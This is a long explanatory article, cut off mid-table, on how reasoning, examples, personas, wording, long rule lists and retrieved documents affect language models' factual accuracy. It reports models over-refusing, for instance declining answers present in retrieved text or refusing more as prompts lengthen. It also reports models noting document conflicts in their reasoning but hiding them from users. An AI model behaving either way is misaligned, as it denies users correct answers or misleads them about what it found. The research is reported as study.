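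Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, studied what happens inside two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. To answer one question, a model had to add 93 to the age at which Mozart died. Filler between the question and the answer raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on such questions from 54% to 72%. Filler before the question didn't help, which makes sense because the model can use only the preceding text when it processes each token.

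On questions that required adding two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, the researchers could read the intermediate values from the model's activations. The first number appeared at the early dots, the second at later ones, and the sum just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, the two numbers were usually there but the sum was missing. The researchers also copied the stored computation at the dots from one question into another with the same number to add but a different fact. With 100 dots, the model gave the first question's answer 13% of the time, and that answer became much more probable overall. The model therefore uses information stored at the dots that a reader can't see in the text.

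Gekhman and colleagues found that repeating "Let me think." improved performance on SimpleQA-Verified up to a length of 2,048 tokens, but performance declined at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384. No length helped as much as real reasoning across many attempts.

The content of the reasoning trace accounts for much of the rest. When a model reasons about a simple factual question, it usually lists candidate answers, describes searches it might run and mentions related facts, rather than deriving the answer. The researchers call the effect of those related facts factual priming, after the psychological theory that thinking of one concept makes related ones easier to retrieve.

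To test this, the researchers extracted the facts from each reasoning trace and removed any that restated the question or revealed the answer. They then gave the model the remaining list with reasoning switched off. The list helped more than meaningless text of similar length. It also helped with reasoning on, and on EntityQuestions, replacing the trace with a short list worked as well as the full reasoning.

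In one example, researchers asked the model to name the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning off, it answered Jitari Malla. In its reasoning trace, it listed the kings in order. When the researchers supplied the first nine as context, it correctly answered Birendra, but when they supplied filler text of the same length, it named the seventh king. A user can try something similar by asking the model to list what it knows about a subject before answering, although the facts in this experiment came from reasoning traces, not from such a request.

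### Invented facts in the reasoning

The facts a model lists may be false. Gekhman and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash web search and had it check every fact extracted from 100 of its own reasoning traces per question. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of traces with only correct facts led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of traces with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

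Hard questions could produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, so the researchers also compared traces for the same question. They plotted accuracy after false facts against accuracy after correct ones and found slopes of 0.84 and 0.86, where 1 would indicate no consistent difference. A false fact still went with a lower chance of a correct answer, but the difference seems smaller than the overall percentages suggest. This comparison doesn't prove that the false fact caused the error, since both may result from the same earlier mistake in the trace.

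Deliberately inserting bad text gives better evidence of cause. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025), researchers inserted incorrect, irrelevant or misdirecting passages into the traces of reasoning models, and accuracy fell for every type of passage. They examined 30 failures that followed an irrelevant passage, and in 28 of them the model had continued that passage's line of thought.

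Choosing reasoning traces by their facts could improve accuracy. In a simulation by Gekhman and colleagues, keeping only traces that stated facts and made no factual errors raised accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified from 27.9% to 31.3%. In practice, though, someone has to look up the intermediate facts, and looking up the answer will often be less work.

### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Increasing the amount of reasoning barely changed accuracy for most of the 14 models tested in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025). The models answered three sets of factual questions without search. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest and got almost the same number of questions right. GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b gained 3–5 points on one test between low and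 medium effort, then nothing between medium and high.

This doesn't contradict Gekhman and colleagues, who mainly compared reasoning with no reasoning. Zhao and colleagues note that turning reasoning on can still help, but that the gains level off as the model reasons more.

Wrong answers often increased with more reasoning. On SimpleQA, the share of questions that gpt-oss-20b answered incorrectly rose by 25 percentage points with more reasoning effort. The prompt had told it to answer only when sure and otherwise say "I don't know", and 95% of the new errors were on questions where it had previously abstained. Grok-3 mini made fewer errors with more reasoning, but mainly because it abstained more often. In both cases, extra reasoning mostly changed how often the model answered.

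The traces suggest how a model can come to treat a guess as an answer. Asked about an award from the AAAI, an association for AI research, gpt-oss-20b first wrote "maybe in 2005". At high effort, it then mentioned checking a CV and a list on the association's website, neither of which it could consult, and wrote that it was "fairly sure" of the wrong year. Across a sample of its errors on SimpleQA, the wrong answer first appeared 46% of the way through the trace at low effort and 17% at high effort, where the model spent the rest of the longer trace returning to it.

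Zhao and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why reasoning cannot supply a missing fact. Let $A$ be the true answer to a question $c$, $\hat p$ the trained model, $T$ everything it writes, and $\hat R$ its final answer. If $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another, then

$$I(A;\hat R \mid c) \;\le\; I(A;T \mid c) \;\le\; I(A;\hat p \mid c).$$

The final answer can't contain more information about the truth than the model did at the start. For an arbitrary fact with $m$ equally likely answers, the chance of error is at least

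$$1 - \frac{I(A;\hat p \mid c) + \log 2}{\log m}.$$

When a model's weights contain nothing about someone's birthday, it has 365 possible dates to choose from. This formula then guarantees an error rate of at least 88%, however long the model reasons, and a pure guess would be wrong 99.7% of the time. The bound hardly applies when the weights contain the fact but the model fails to recall it.

Forcing a model to keep reasoning can also reduce accuracy on tasks that normally benefit from reasoning. In one experiment in *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025), accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average trace grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at 15,980 tokens. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, describes the same rise and fall in several other studies. The experiment produced its longest traces by repeatedly making the model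 continue, so they are weaker evidence about models that decide when to stop.

Ordinary reasoning modes are also sometimes less accurate than direct answers. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), a test of operations on individual characters, thinking lowered Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy at recognising palindromes and made practically no difference to Gemma4-31B on character tasks where its accuracy was already nearly perfect. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports that thinking models beat ordinary instruction-tuned models on four of six benchmarks but did worse on LogiQA2, where the researchers believe recognising a pattern matters more than computing.

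Such losses are not typical. *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) found limited evidence that thinking significantly harms the accuracy of Qwen3 models, even on questions chosen because they need little thought. The more certain drawback was a longer wait for answers.

### Wrong answers that look more certain

Written reasoning can reduce errors but make the remaining ones harder to catch. Some detection software uses the probabilities a model assigns to its own words, on the assumption that they will be lower when it fabricates. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2025) tests whether this method still works with step-by-step prompting. In the paper's example, a model asked when the Earth is closest to the Sun answers "during the summer", although the correct answer is early January. A detector gives this reply a high hallucination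 score. When the model first writes a few steps about the Earth's orbit, it reaches the same wrong answer, but the score is only average.

The researchers measured the effect on multiple-choice tests with AUROC, the chance that a correct answer receives a higher confidence score than an incorrect one. A score of 50 is no better than a coin toss. These are the results on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions:

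| Model and prompt | Accuracy | Uncertainty (entropy) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, direct | 90.5% | 24.0 | 86.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with steps | 97.7% | 6.6 | 77.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, direct | 67.4% | 67.7 | 78.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, with steps | 87.9% | 4.9 | 70.2 |

Both models made far fewer mistakes when asked to reason step by step, so the prompt helped on balance. But they also became less uncertain when they were wrong, and their probabilities became less useful for identifying wrong answers. DeepSeek's model, which is trained for reasoning, ended up more confident than Llama despite making more errors.

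Cheng and colleagues found a similar problem on open questions and summaries when detectors relied on a model's internal activations or its reported certainty. Methods that compare several replies to the same question held up better, but they still miss errors the model makes every time. Most of the models tested were small, but anyone who adds step-by-step reasoning to a system that already screens for fabrications should retest the screening, because a threshold chosen for direct answers may let more of the remaining errors through.

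## Examples, personas and wording

Besides asking for intermediate steps, developers can change how a model answers by rewording the request, giving the model a role to play, or putting solved examples of the task in the prompt. Including solved examples is called few-shot prompting, and a prompt without any is called zero-shot.

### What solved examples supply

Suppose a prompt contains one film review followed by "negative", another followed by "positive", and a third followed by nothing. The model will probably continue with one of those two words, even though nobody told it what the task was. The examples show what to judge, which answers are possible and how to write them. In symbols, the model picks from a set of labels $\mathcal{C}$ the label

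$$\hat y = \arg\max_{y\in\mathcal{C}} P(y \mid x_1,y_1,\dots,x_k,y_k,x),$$

where $x_1,\dots,x_k$ are the example reviews, $y_1,\dots,y_k$ are their labels and $x$ is the new review.

Examples in a prompt can improve a model's scores even when their labels are random. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested 12 models, the largest of them GPT-3, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, usually with 16 examples in the prompt. In one condition they replaced each label with a random one from the permitted set, so a positive review might carry the label "negative". Scores fell by only 0–5 points and mostly stayed well above the scores without examples.

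Two other changes did more damage. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3–16 points in most set-ups, and using random English words as labels lowered them by 5–16 points when the model predicted the label directly. Correct labels still helped somewhat, since the model GPT-J lost nearly 10 points on classification when every label was wrong. But these older models gained most from examples that showed the kind of text to expect, the range of labels and the format.

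Examples can't supply facts they don't contain. The pair "Who wrote *Emma*? Jane Austen" shows a model that it should reply with a name, but not who wrote some obscure pamphlet. A set of examples in which every answer is a name could also encourage the model to guess, because none of them shows "I don't know" as an acceptable answer.

Examples can supply missing information when a task depends on a convention. In *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a reasoning model's accuracy at sorting Amazon reviews into five levels rose from 76.8% with no examples to 91.3% with 30. The wording of a lukewarm review can leave it unclear whether the customer gave three stars or four, and rated examples give some indication of how customers in that dataset use the scale.

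### Examples and reasoning models

Stronger models usually gain less from examples. In *TextReasoningBench* (2026), four examples typically improved GPT-5.2's text classification by 1–3% in relative terms. For instance, its score for sorting news articles by topic rose from 86.7 to 88.1 when it also reasoned step by step. The much smaller Qwen3-8B often gained more than 10%, though its score for classifying questions fell by about 4% in one set-up.

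Examples that contain long reasoning traces can lower accuracy, and *From Harm to Help* (2025) reports that they did so for every reasoning model tested. On GPQA Diamond, the set of PhD-level science questions, accuracy fell by 1–5% with one example and 4–8% with three. On a mathematics competition, it fell by up to 35% with three examples. Some of these models had been trained on traces in the same style as the examples, so an unfamiliar style cannot fully explain the drops.

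*Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* compares several prompts on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. One uses the dataset's own examples, which are worked solutions written by people. Another gives each model examples taken from its own correct solutions to practice problems.

| Model | Problem only | With "Let's think step by step" | Eight dataset examples | Eight of the model's own solutions |
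|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral 7B | 83.8% | 86.1% | 73.0% | 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.6% | 90.9% | 86.4% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.3% | 81.4% | 79.8% | 75.8% |

Llama, the model with the least specialised training in reasoning, gained 12.5 points from the dataset's examples. Mathstral, which its developers tuned for mathematics, lost almost 11 points with those examples but hardly any when shown its own solutions. The researchers suggest that imitating somebody else's style hampers a model that can already set out a solution. All three models are small and old by current standards. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) similarly finds that, for strong models, examples mainly align the output format and rarely beat a zero-shot prompt.

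Format can also make an accuracy score misleading. With one example from the dataset in the prompt, Qwen2.5 scored 3.0% when software checked only for a final number after four hash marks, the format of the dataset's solutions. When the researchers asked the model to state its final answer as a single number, it scored 86.9%. Most of the apparent errors were correct answers in the wrong format. Adding more examples would have greatly raised the first score without making the model much better at mathematics.

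### Small changes in wording

Researchers have long known that trivial changes to a prompt can affect a model's accuracy. Sclar and colleagues (2024) varied only features such as spacing, separators and capital letters, and saw accuracy on some models swing by up to 76 points (recounted in Eliav's *Prompt Design at Scale*, 2026). A 2024 study by He and colleagues compared plain text with three structured formats on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. No format was always best, and GPT-4, the more capable model, was less sensitive to the choice.

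Advice about wording often concerns politeness. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 1*, asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions 100 times per prompt. One prompt began "Please answer the following question" and another "I order you to answer the following question". GPT-4o was right 61 percentage points more often after "Please" on one question, and 63 points more often after "I order you" on another.

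Chance can't explain gaps that large. With 100 independent runs per prompt, it might produce a gap of about 20 points on one of the 198 questions, but not 60. Yet the gains and losses largely cancelled out. GPT-4o answered the same share of questions correctly in all 100 runs under both prompts, and the share it got right in a majority of runs differed by only 4 points, which was not significant. For GPT-4o-mini, the share right in a majority of runs did rise by about 7 points after "Please", but there was no significant difference at the two stricter thresholds.

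Meincke and colleagues say it is unclear why the phrases affect results on single questions. One possibility is that the model assigns two options almost equal probability. The researchers set the model to favour the most probable token each time, so changing a word could shift the probabilities slightly and reverse the answer in most of the runs. Whether the reversal helps would then depend on which option was right, not on politeness. A user who tries both phrases on one question could therefore see a large, repeatable improvement that won't carry over to the next question.

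The instruction to reply in the form "The correct answer is ..." had a more consistent effect. Without it, the share of questions GPT-4o answered correctly every time fell by 8.6 points, and GPT-4o-mini's share fell by 12.1. But the share they answered correctly in a majority of runs changed by only 1.5 points, in opposite directions for the two models. The instruction seems to have made the answers vary less between runs without improving the models' knowledge.

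### Expert personas

Many prompts begin by assigning a persona, such as "You are an expert historian". This makes the model more likely to write and reason like a historian, but it adds no historical facts. A persona could help the model recall facts it has stored, as other text in the prompt can, or it could change only the tone.

*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) found that expert personas usually improved performance or made no significant difference. Irrelevant details in a persona lowered performance by almost 30 points in some cases. The researchers tried to make models ignore such details, but this worked only for the largest and most capable ones.

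*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) cites a study in which Zheng and colleagues found that personas in system prompts do not reliably improve accuracy on factual questions. It also cites studies in which roles improved reasoning or adaptation to a specialist field. Asking a model to act as a historian makes sense if the user wants a historian's style, but it is weak protection against factual errors such as wrong dates.

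### Thirty-eight prompts for one task

Researchers usually test one or two prompting techniques at a time, but *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared 38 prompts on 100 yes-or-no questions about the future, such as whether the company X would declare bankruptcy in 2024. The training data of the four models tested ended before the answers were known. A control prompt asked for a probability in a fixed format, and each of the other 37 added something, such as a persona, solved examples, a request for step-by-step reasoning or an emotional appeal.

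The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score,

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the forecast probability and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The four models averaged between 0.208 and 0.227.

In the main analysis, no prompt significantly improved on the control. The short persona changed the score by −0.001 and the solved examples by +0.007, neither significantly. Two prompts made forecasts clearly worse. One of them, which asked for Bayesian reasoning (updating a probability as evidence comes in), raised the score by 0.030 and moved forecasts further from 50%, to an average distance of 20 points, compared with 13 for the control. This prompt may have made forecasts more extreme without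 making them better informed, although step-by-step reasoning made them almost as extreme without such harm.

A simpler analysis did show three significant gains, including one for starting from the base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past. But that analysis treated about 390 forecasts as independent, although they concerned only 100 questions. In a second study, the researchers combined the prompts that had looked promising and added two reasoning models. Starting from the base rate and reasoning step by step had each seemed to improve the score by 0.011 in the main analysis, but combining them changed it by 0.000. Prompts from OpenAI's and Anthropic's automatic prompt generators didn't robustly help either, and a prompt written by experienced human forecasters worsened the score by 0.023.

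Forecasting differs from recalling facts because the weights can't contain the answer, but the experiment is still a useful warning about testing many prompts at once. If 37 prompts all have no effect, about two will pass the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance by luck.

### Automatic prompt search

Software can also write and test prompts. It starts with a prompt and a set of questions with known answers. A language model writes a variant, the software scores it on the questions, and the language model revises the wording based on the errors. The software keeps the better versions and repeats the cycle until the budget runs out.

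Suppose a museum's chatbot often gives the year a building's construction began, while the curators want the year it opened. A search for better prompts might change "Give the date of the building" to "Give the year the building opened to the public". The new prompt corrects every error caused by the ambiguity, but not errors about dates the model never learned.

GEPA, a method that Agrawal and colleagues published in 2025, uses a model to revise prompts and gives it more than a score. It runs the current prompt on a small batch of examples, then passes the model a record of each run, including the reasoning and any written feedback. The model diagnoses the failures and rewrites the instruction. If the new prompt does better on the same batch, GEPA scores it on a larger set. It then picks the next prompt to revise from those that are best on at least one example, not just the one with the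 highest average. A prompt that solves a few unusual cases can therefore still be used to develop a better one.

Schulhoff and colleagues compared automatic prompt search with manual prompt writing in a case study and got the best results by combining the two. A person who knows the subject can spot an instruction that raises the score for the wrong reason.

Any search risks fitting the test set, which means finding a prompt that suits those particular questions and no others. Suppose $m$ prompts all have the same true accuracy $p$, and the software tests each on $n$ questions. If their results vary independently, the best observed score will be about

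$$p + z_m\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

where $z_m$ is the expected maximum of $m$ draws from a standard normal distribution. For 50 prompts, $z_m$ is about 2.25. With a true accuracy of 70% and 100 questions, the winner will appear to score about 80%, even though it is no better than the rest. With 1,000 questions, it will appear to score about 73%. Prompts that face the same questions share some of their luck, so the inflation is usually smaller, but a score from the questions that guided the search is still too optimistic. Developers can get a fair estimate by setting other questions aside and using them only once, after the search has ended.

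### Too many instructions

Developers often respond to each new error by adding a rule to the system prompt. Eliav tested how many rules five models could follow at once. Each model wrote short essays under 10 to 160 rules on such things as the number of words, the first word, the closing sentence, and words to include or avoid. A program checked each essay against every rule. The table shows how often a model followed all of them. The last row is calculated for an imaginary model with an independent 95% chance of following each rule.

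| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules | 120 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% | 0% |
| 95% per rule (calculated) | 59.9% | 35.8% | 12.9% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

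With 80 rules, perfect compliance almost never occurred. This measure is very strict, because the imaginary model fails it despite breaking only one rule in twenty. Qwen 27B's results are close to those calculated for that model. To match its actual results, Claude Sonnet 5 would need to follow each rule 99.4% of the time with 10 rules but only 96.5% with 40, so it seems to have followed individual rules less reliably as the list grew. The drop is more striking because the shorter lists contained a larger share of the harder rules.

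Using Markdown headings and bullets instead of plain text made little consistent difference. Some models did better with the rules in the system prompt, and others with them in the user's message. Gemini did much worse with 40 or more rules in prose or a table, and sometimes returned a fragment of its checking process instead of an essay.

The experiment measures compliance, but its results matter for accuracy when one of eighty rules tells the model to admit ignorance or check a date. The model could break that rule as easily as any other.

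Instructions can also conflict. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, distinguish contradictions from "soft conflicts", which are pairs that a model can satisfy together only with difficulty. Writing at least 300 words without repeating any word is an example. To estimate the conflict in a list, they gave a model every pair of instructions separately, sampled several responses, and counted those that broke at least one of the two. For a list $s$ of $k$ instructions, with a count $c_{ij}$ for instructions $i$ and $j$, the conflict score is

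$$c_s = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \ne j} c_{ij}.$$

The average conflict score rose from 0.24 for two instructions to 2.03 for ten, while the share of instructions that Llama 3.3 70B followed fell from 88% to 66%. Elder and colleagues conclude that growing conflict explains part of the fall. However, their formula gives longer lists higher scores because they contain more pairs of instructions, even if no pair becomes harder. For $k$ instructions, the score equals $k-1$ times the average count per pair, and that average is 0.24 for two instructions and 0.23 for ten. The count also includes failures on an instruction that the model would have broken even if it had been given alone.

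Comparing lists of equal length avoids the first problem. Among these, the model tended to comply less with lists that had higher conflict scores, even after it had revised its responses. The correlation was −0.79 for lists of two instructions and −0.37 for lists of ten. Developers can therefore use the score to find troublesome pairs of instructions, though it predicts compliance less well for long prompts.

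### Developers' move to shorter prompts

Developers of the newest models have begun to cut instructions and examples that they once recommended. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed over 80% of the system prompt for its programming agent, Claude Code, when using models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. The company saw no measurable loss on its coding evaluations.

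Conflicting instructions were part of the reason. In records of its staff's work, Anthropic found requests that contained both an instruction to leave documentation as appropriate and an instruction not to add comments. It replaced the old system prompt's default of writing no comments with an instruction to match the surrounding code, which gives the right result in both heavily and sparsely documented projects. The company also found that examples of how to use a tool limited newer models to a narrow range of approaches.

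The advice depends on the model. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Anthropic's Cat Wu explains that only the most advanced models get the short prompt, while older ones keep the full version. She also describes instructions that were right about 90% of the time. Such an instruction misleads the model the rest of the time, because the model receives the system prompt with every request.

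OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* similarly warns that prompts written for earlier models often specify too much of the process, which can lead to mechanical answers. *Using GPT-5.6* reports that leaner system prompts improved scores by roughly 10–15% in a sample of OpenAI's internal tests of coding agents and reduced token use by 41–66%. The company calls these ranges directional and expects results to vary with the task. Its advice covers repeated instructions, examples and tool descriptions together, so the figures don't show which cuts helped. For OpenAI's newer models, *Using GPT-6.2* offers sample instructions for particular behaviours and suggests that developers try one when they see that behaviour in their own application.

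These are coding results and do not measure factual accuracy. OpenAI recommends removing one group of instructions or examples at a time, repeating the same tests after each cut, and keeping any example that corrects a measured gap. For a product that answers factual questions, those tests need to count wrong answers and abstentions separately. Otherwise a developer could delete the instruction that stopped the model from guessing and see no change in the score.

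## Supplying documents in the prompt

A document in the prompt can give a model facts it didn't already have, which rewording the question, adding a persona or asking for step-by-step reasoning can't do. Users can supply a document themselves, for example by pasting a contract into a chatbot. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) automates this with software that searches a collection for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt.

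Zhao and colleagues showed that a model working alone can't put more information about the true answer $A$ into its reply $\hat R$ than its training gave it. With a document $D$ in the prompt, that limit becomes

$$I(A;\hat R \mid c) \;\le\; I(A;\hat p, D \mid c),$$

where $c$ is the question and $\hat p$ the trained model. The right-hand side can be large even if the weights contain nothing about the question, because $D$ may state the answer.

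Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* and tested it on 82 world leadership positions that changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. They asked the same model questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?" and let it search a copy of Wikipedia from one date or the other.

| Copy of Wikipedia | Correct on the leaders of 2016 | Correct on the leaders of 2018 |
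|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 70% | 4% |
| December 2018 | 12% | 68% |

This system is now dated. The part that wrote the answers had only 400 million weights, and the researchers had trained it together with the search component, whereas developers today usually add passages to the prompt of a finished model. Still, swapping one copy of Wikipedia for the other updated most of the answers without changing any weights. With the outdated copy, the model was almost always wrong about the new leaders.

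### From the question to the answer

A RAG system has to form a query, search, select passages, place them in the prompt and produce an answer, and it can fail at any of these steps.

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, use the invented claim "The founder of Acme was born in France". Checking it takes three passages: Mira founded Acme, Mira was born in Alder, and Alder is a city in France. A search that uses the claim as its query may miss the passage about Alder, which shares only the word "France" with the claim. A model can instead write several queries, using each result to word the next, but then one wrong answer can misdirect the later queries.

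Search software ranks the passages in the collection. An older method, BM25, scores the words that a query and a passage share. Dense retrieval turns both into vectors, so it can match "doctor" with "physician". Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and gave each passage $z$ a probability for the question $x$,

$$p(z \mid x) \propto \exp\big(\mathbf d(z)^{\top}\mathbf q(x)\big),$$

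where $\mathbf d(z)$ and $\mathbf q(x)$ are the two vectors. A high score means that the passage resembles the question, which is no guarantee that it contains the answer.

Usually only a few passages reach the prompt. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave models the top five results of each search, each cut to its first 512 tokens. For 13.5% of their questions, the cut removed the answer from every document known to contain it. Some systems use a language model to rank the passages. *Which Reranking Conclusions Survive the Answer Interface?* (2026) points out that the wording of the ranking prompt can matter as much as the ranking method.

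The position of a passage in the prompt also affects accuracy. Eliav recounts a 2023 study by Liu and colleagues in which models used information near the beginning or end of a long prompt better than information in the middle.

A model can give a wrong answer even when the prompt contains the right passage. Pavlíček and colleagues asked a model to check the claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The search found a sentence saying that the holiday honours them, and the model reasoned that the claim was false but entered "supported" in the verdict field. A validation rule then found no supporting passage and changed the verdict to "not enough information".

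The researchers traced such errors through 293 claims, using a 9-billion-parameter model. When the system searched a small store built from the relevant evidence, it wrongly returned "not enough information" for 34 claims. For 33 of them, the complete evidence was already in the prompt, so more searching could not have corrected the errors. The model had abstained on 15 of those 33, and the validation rules had overturned its verdict on the other 18. When the same system searched full collections, including about 20 million Wikipedia passages, its accuracy fell by 17–29 points, and letting the model search repeatedly did not recover the loss.

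### Relevant and sufficient documents

A passage can be relevant to a question without containing enough information to answer it. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient for a question if and only if some answer is plausible given the information in the context. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is relevant but insufficient, since there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. The definition doesn't require the answer to be true, so the museum leaflet with the misprinted year is a sufficient context for the question about the lighthouse.

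The models in this study answered more often when given documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% without documents to 52% with them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 100% to 18.6%. Many of the additional answers were wrong. But the models also answered correctly in 35–62% of the cases where the documents were insufficient. The researchers believe this was mostly because the models had learned the missing information in training. Blocking every answer that lacks sufficient documents would therefore remove many correct ones.

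A strict instruction to use only the supplied documents can stop a model from giving correct answers it could otherwise produce. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B with an instruction to answer only from the supplied context and otherwise reply "Not enough information". Given three true but off-topic passages, the model abstained in all 147 runs. It was right in 83.7% of runs when it had no documents and was allowed to use its own knowledge, compared with 77.6% when it received retrieved passages. For example, it could answer that Colin Kaepernick played for the San Francisco 49ers, but it abstained when the search missed the relevant passage. The test had only 37 distinct questions, and most were about famous subjects, where documents had little to add.

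*MuninAI* (2026), which describes a system for research groups, reports the same pattern with three models. The models did worse with five retrieved abstracts than with no documents, because they declined to give values that were missing from the abstracts. Models can be too cautious even when the search succeeds. In pilot runs for *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a third of one commercial product's failures were cases where it declined to answer even though the answer was in the retrieved text.

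### Documents that contradict the weights

The world-leader test worked because the model followed the documents. The same tendency does harm when a document is wrong, and often nothing in the text shows whether it contains an update or an error.

Fasolino inserted false details into retrieved passages, such as the Eiffel Tower being in Madrid. With one altered passage, the model failed on 36% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, and with three it failed on 72%. Many of these failures were abstentions. The model repeated the false detail in 11–24% of runs, depending on the number of altered passages.

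Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, tested five newer models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open-weight models. They chose 86 questions on health, psychology and economics that all five could reliably answer, then had a language model write a document supporting a wrong answer to each. In a multiple-choice test, the models usually adopted the document's answer, though GPT-5.4 and Claude kept their own more often than the others. Across this and two older sets of questions, only about a third of responses mentioned the conflict. Gemini and the two open-weight models often noted it in their reasoning but left it out of the answer shown to the user.

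The researchers also gave the models realistic tasks, such as drafting an official leaflet from the false document. Models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones, so warnings were rarest for the errors readers are least likely to notice. Luo and colleagues used no system prompt, so their results don't show how much an instruction to report conflicts would help. A study cited in *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) found that an instruction to abstain works when evidence is missing but not when it is misleading.

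The results of earlier experiments on conflicts between a supplied document and a model's stored answer seem inconsistent. In one experiment, models kept their stored answer 47% of the time, while in another they followed the document 96% of the time. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) attributes the difference to the quality of the false evidence. The first experiment only swapped a name in an existing passage, while the second used fluent text that argued for the false claim. The paper also cites a test in which plausible false documents cut GPT-5.2's accuracy from 89.2% to 33.7%.

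Documents can also contradict each other. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 detected every such contradiction and declined to answer, while many other models relied on one document without comparing it with the others.

### Very long prompts

Some models accept a million tokens, so a developer could skip the search and supply a whole collection of documents. Eliav tested this with 8,780 invented solar systems, guilds and creatures. A program generated them from lists of syllables and numbers, so no model could have learned the facts in training. Eliav wrote the same facts as Markdown, plain text, prose and tables, and supplied between 2,000 and 512,000 tokens of them. Two of the five models received every length, and the other three received at most 128,000 tokens.

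Up to 64,000 tokens, every model recalled 98–100% of the facts in every format. The table shows results for longer texts.

| Model and nominal length in tokens | Markdown | Plain text | Prose | Table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, 128,000 | 81.7% | 38.3% | 86.7% | 86.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, 256,000 | 95.0% | 85.0% | 96.7% | 93.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, 512,000 | 66.7% | 86.7% | 66.7% | 81.7% |
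| Gemini 3.5 Flash, 256,000 | 90.0% | 95.0% | 90.0% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, 512,000 | 100% | 93.3% | 96.7% | 95.0% |

Recall fell sharply for the two Claude models but not for Gemini, and no format was best throughout. Each percentage comes from 60 responses, so the small differences mean little. At the longest setting, the plain text took about 374,000 tokens and the table 512,000. The shorter length may have helped plain text with Sonnet 5, but it doesn't explain Haiku's 38.3%, because plain text was the shortest version there too.

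Eliav also asked for facts that were not in the text, and none of the 5,760 responses invented one. But the correct response to these questions was always to decline, so a model that refused everything would also have scored perfectly.

Some models began refusing to answer as prompts got longer. When a question included a false figure for a star's width and asked whether it was right, Haiku refused 0% of the time at 2,000 tokens, 70% at 64,000 and 90% at 128,000. Sonnet 5 reached 79% at 512,000, and the other three models never exceeded 37%. At 64,000 tokens, Haiku could still recall almost every fact when asked directly, so an inability to find the information probably wasn't why it began refusing.

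The prompts of company chatbots contain both documents and many rules. Tripathi, Allu and Ahmed (2026), in *The Instruction Gap*, gave 13 models 600 business queries, each with relevant passages and instructions for a role such as IT support agent. They counted broken instructions separately from correct answers, fabrications (here, any information that the passages didn't support) and abstentions. These are five of the models, all now superseded:

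| Model | Instructions broken | Correct | Fabricated | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 660 | 88% | 3% | 9% |
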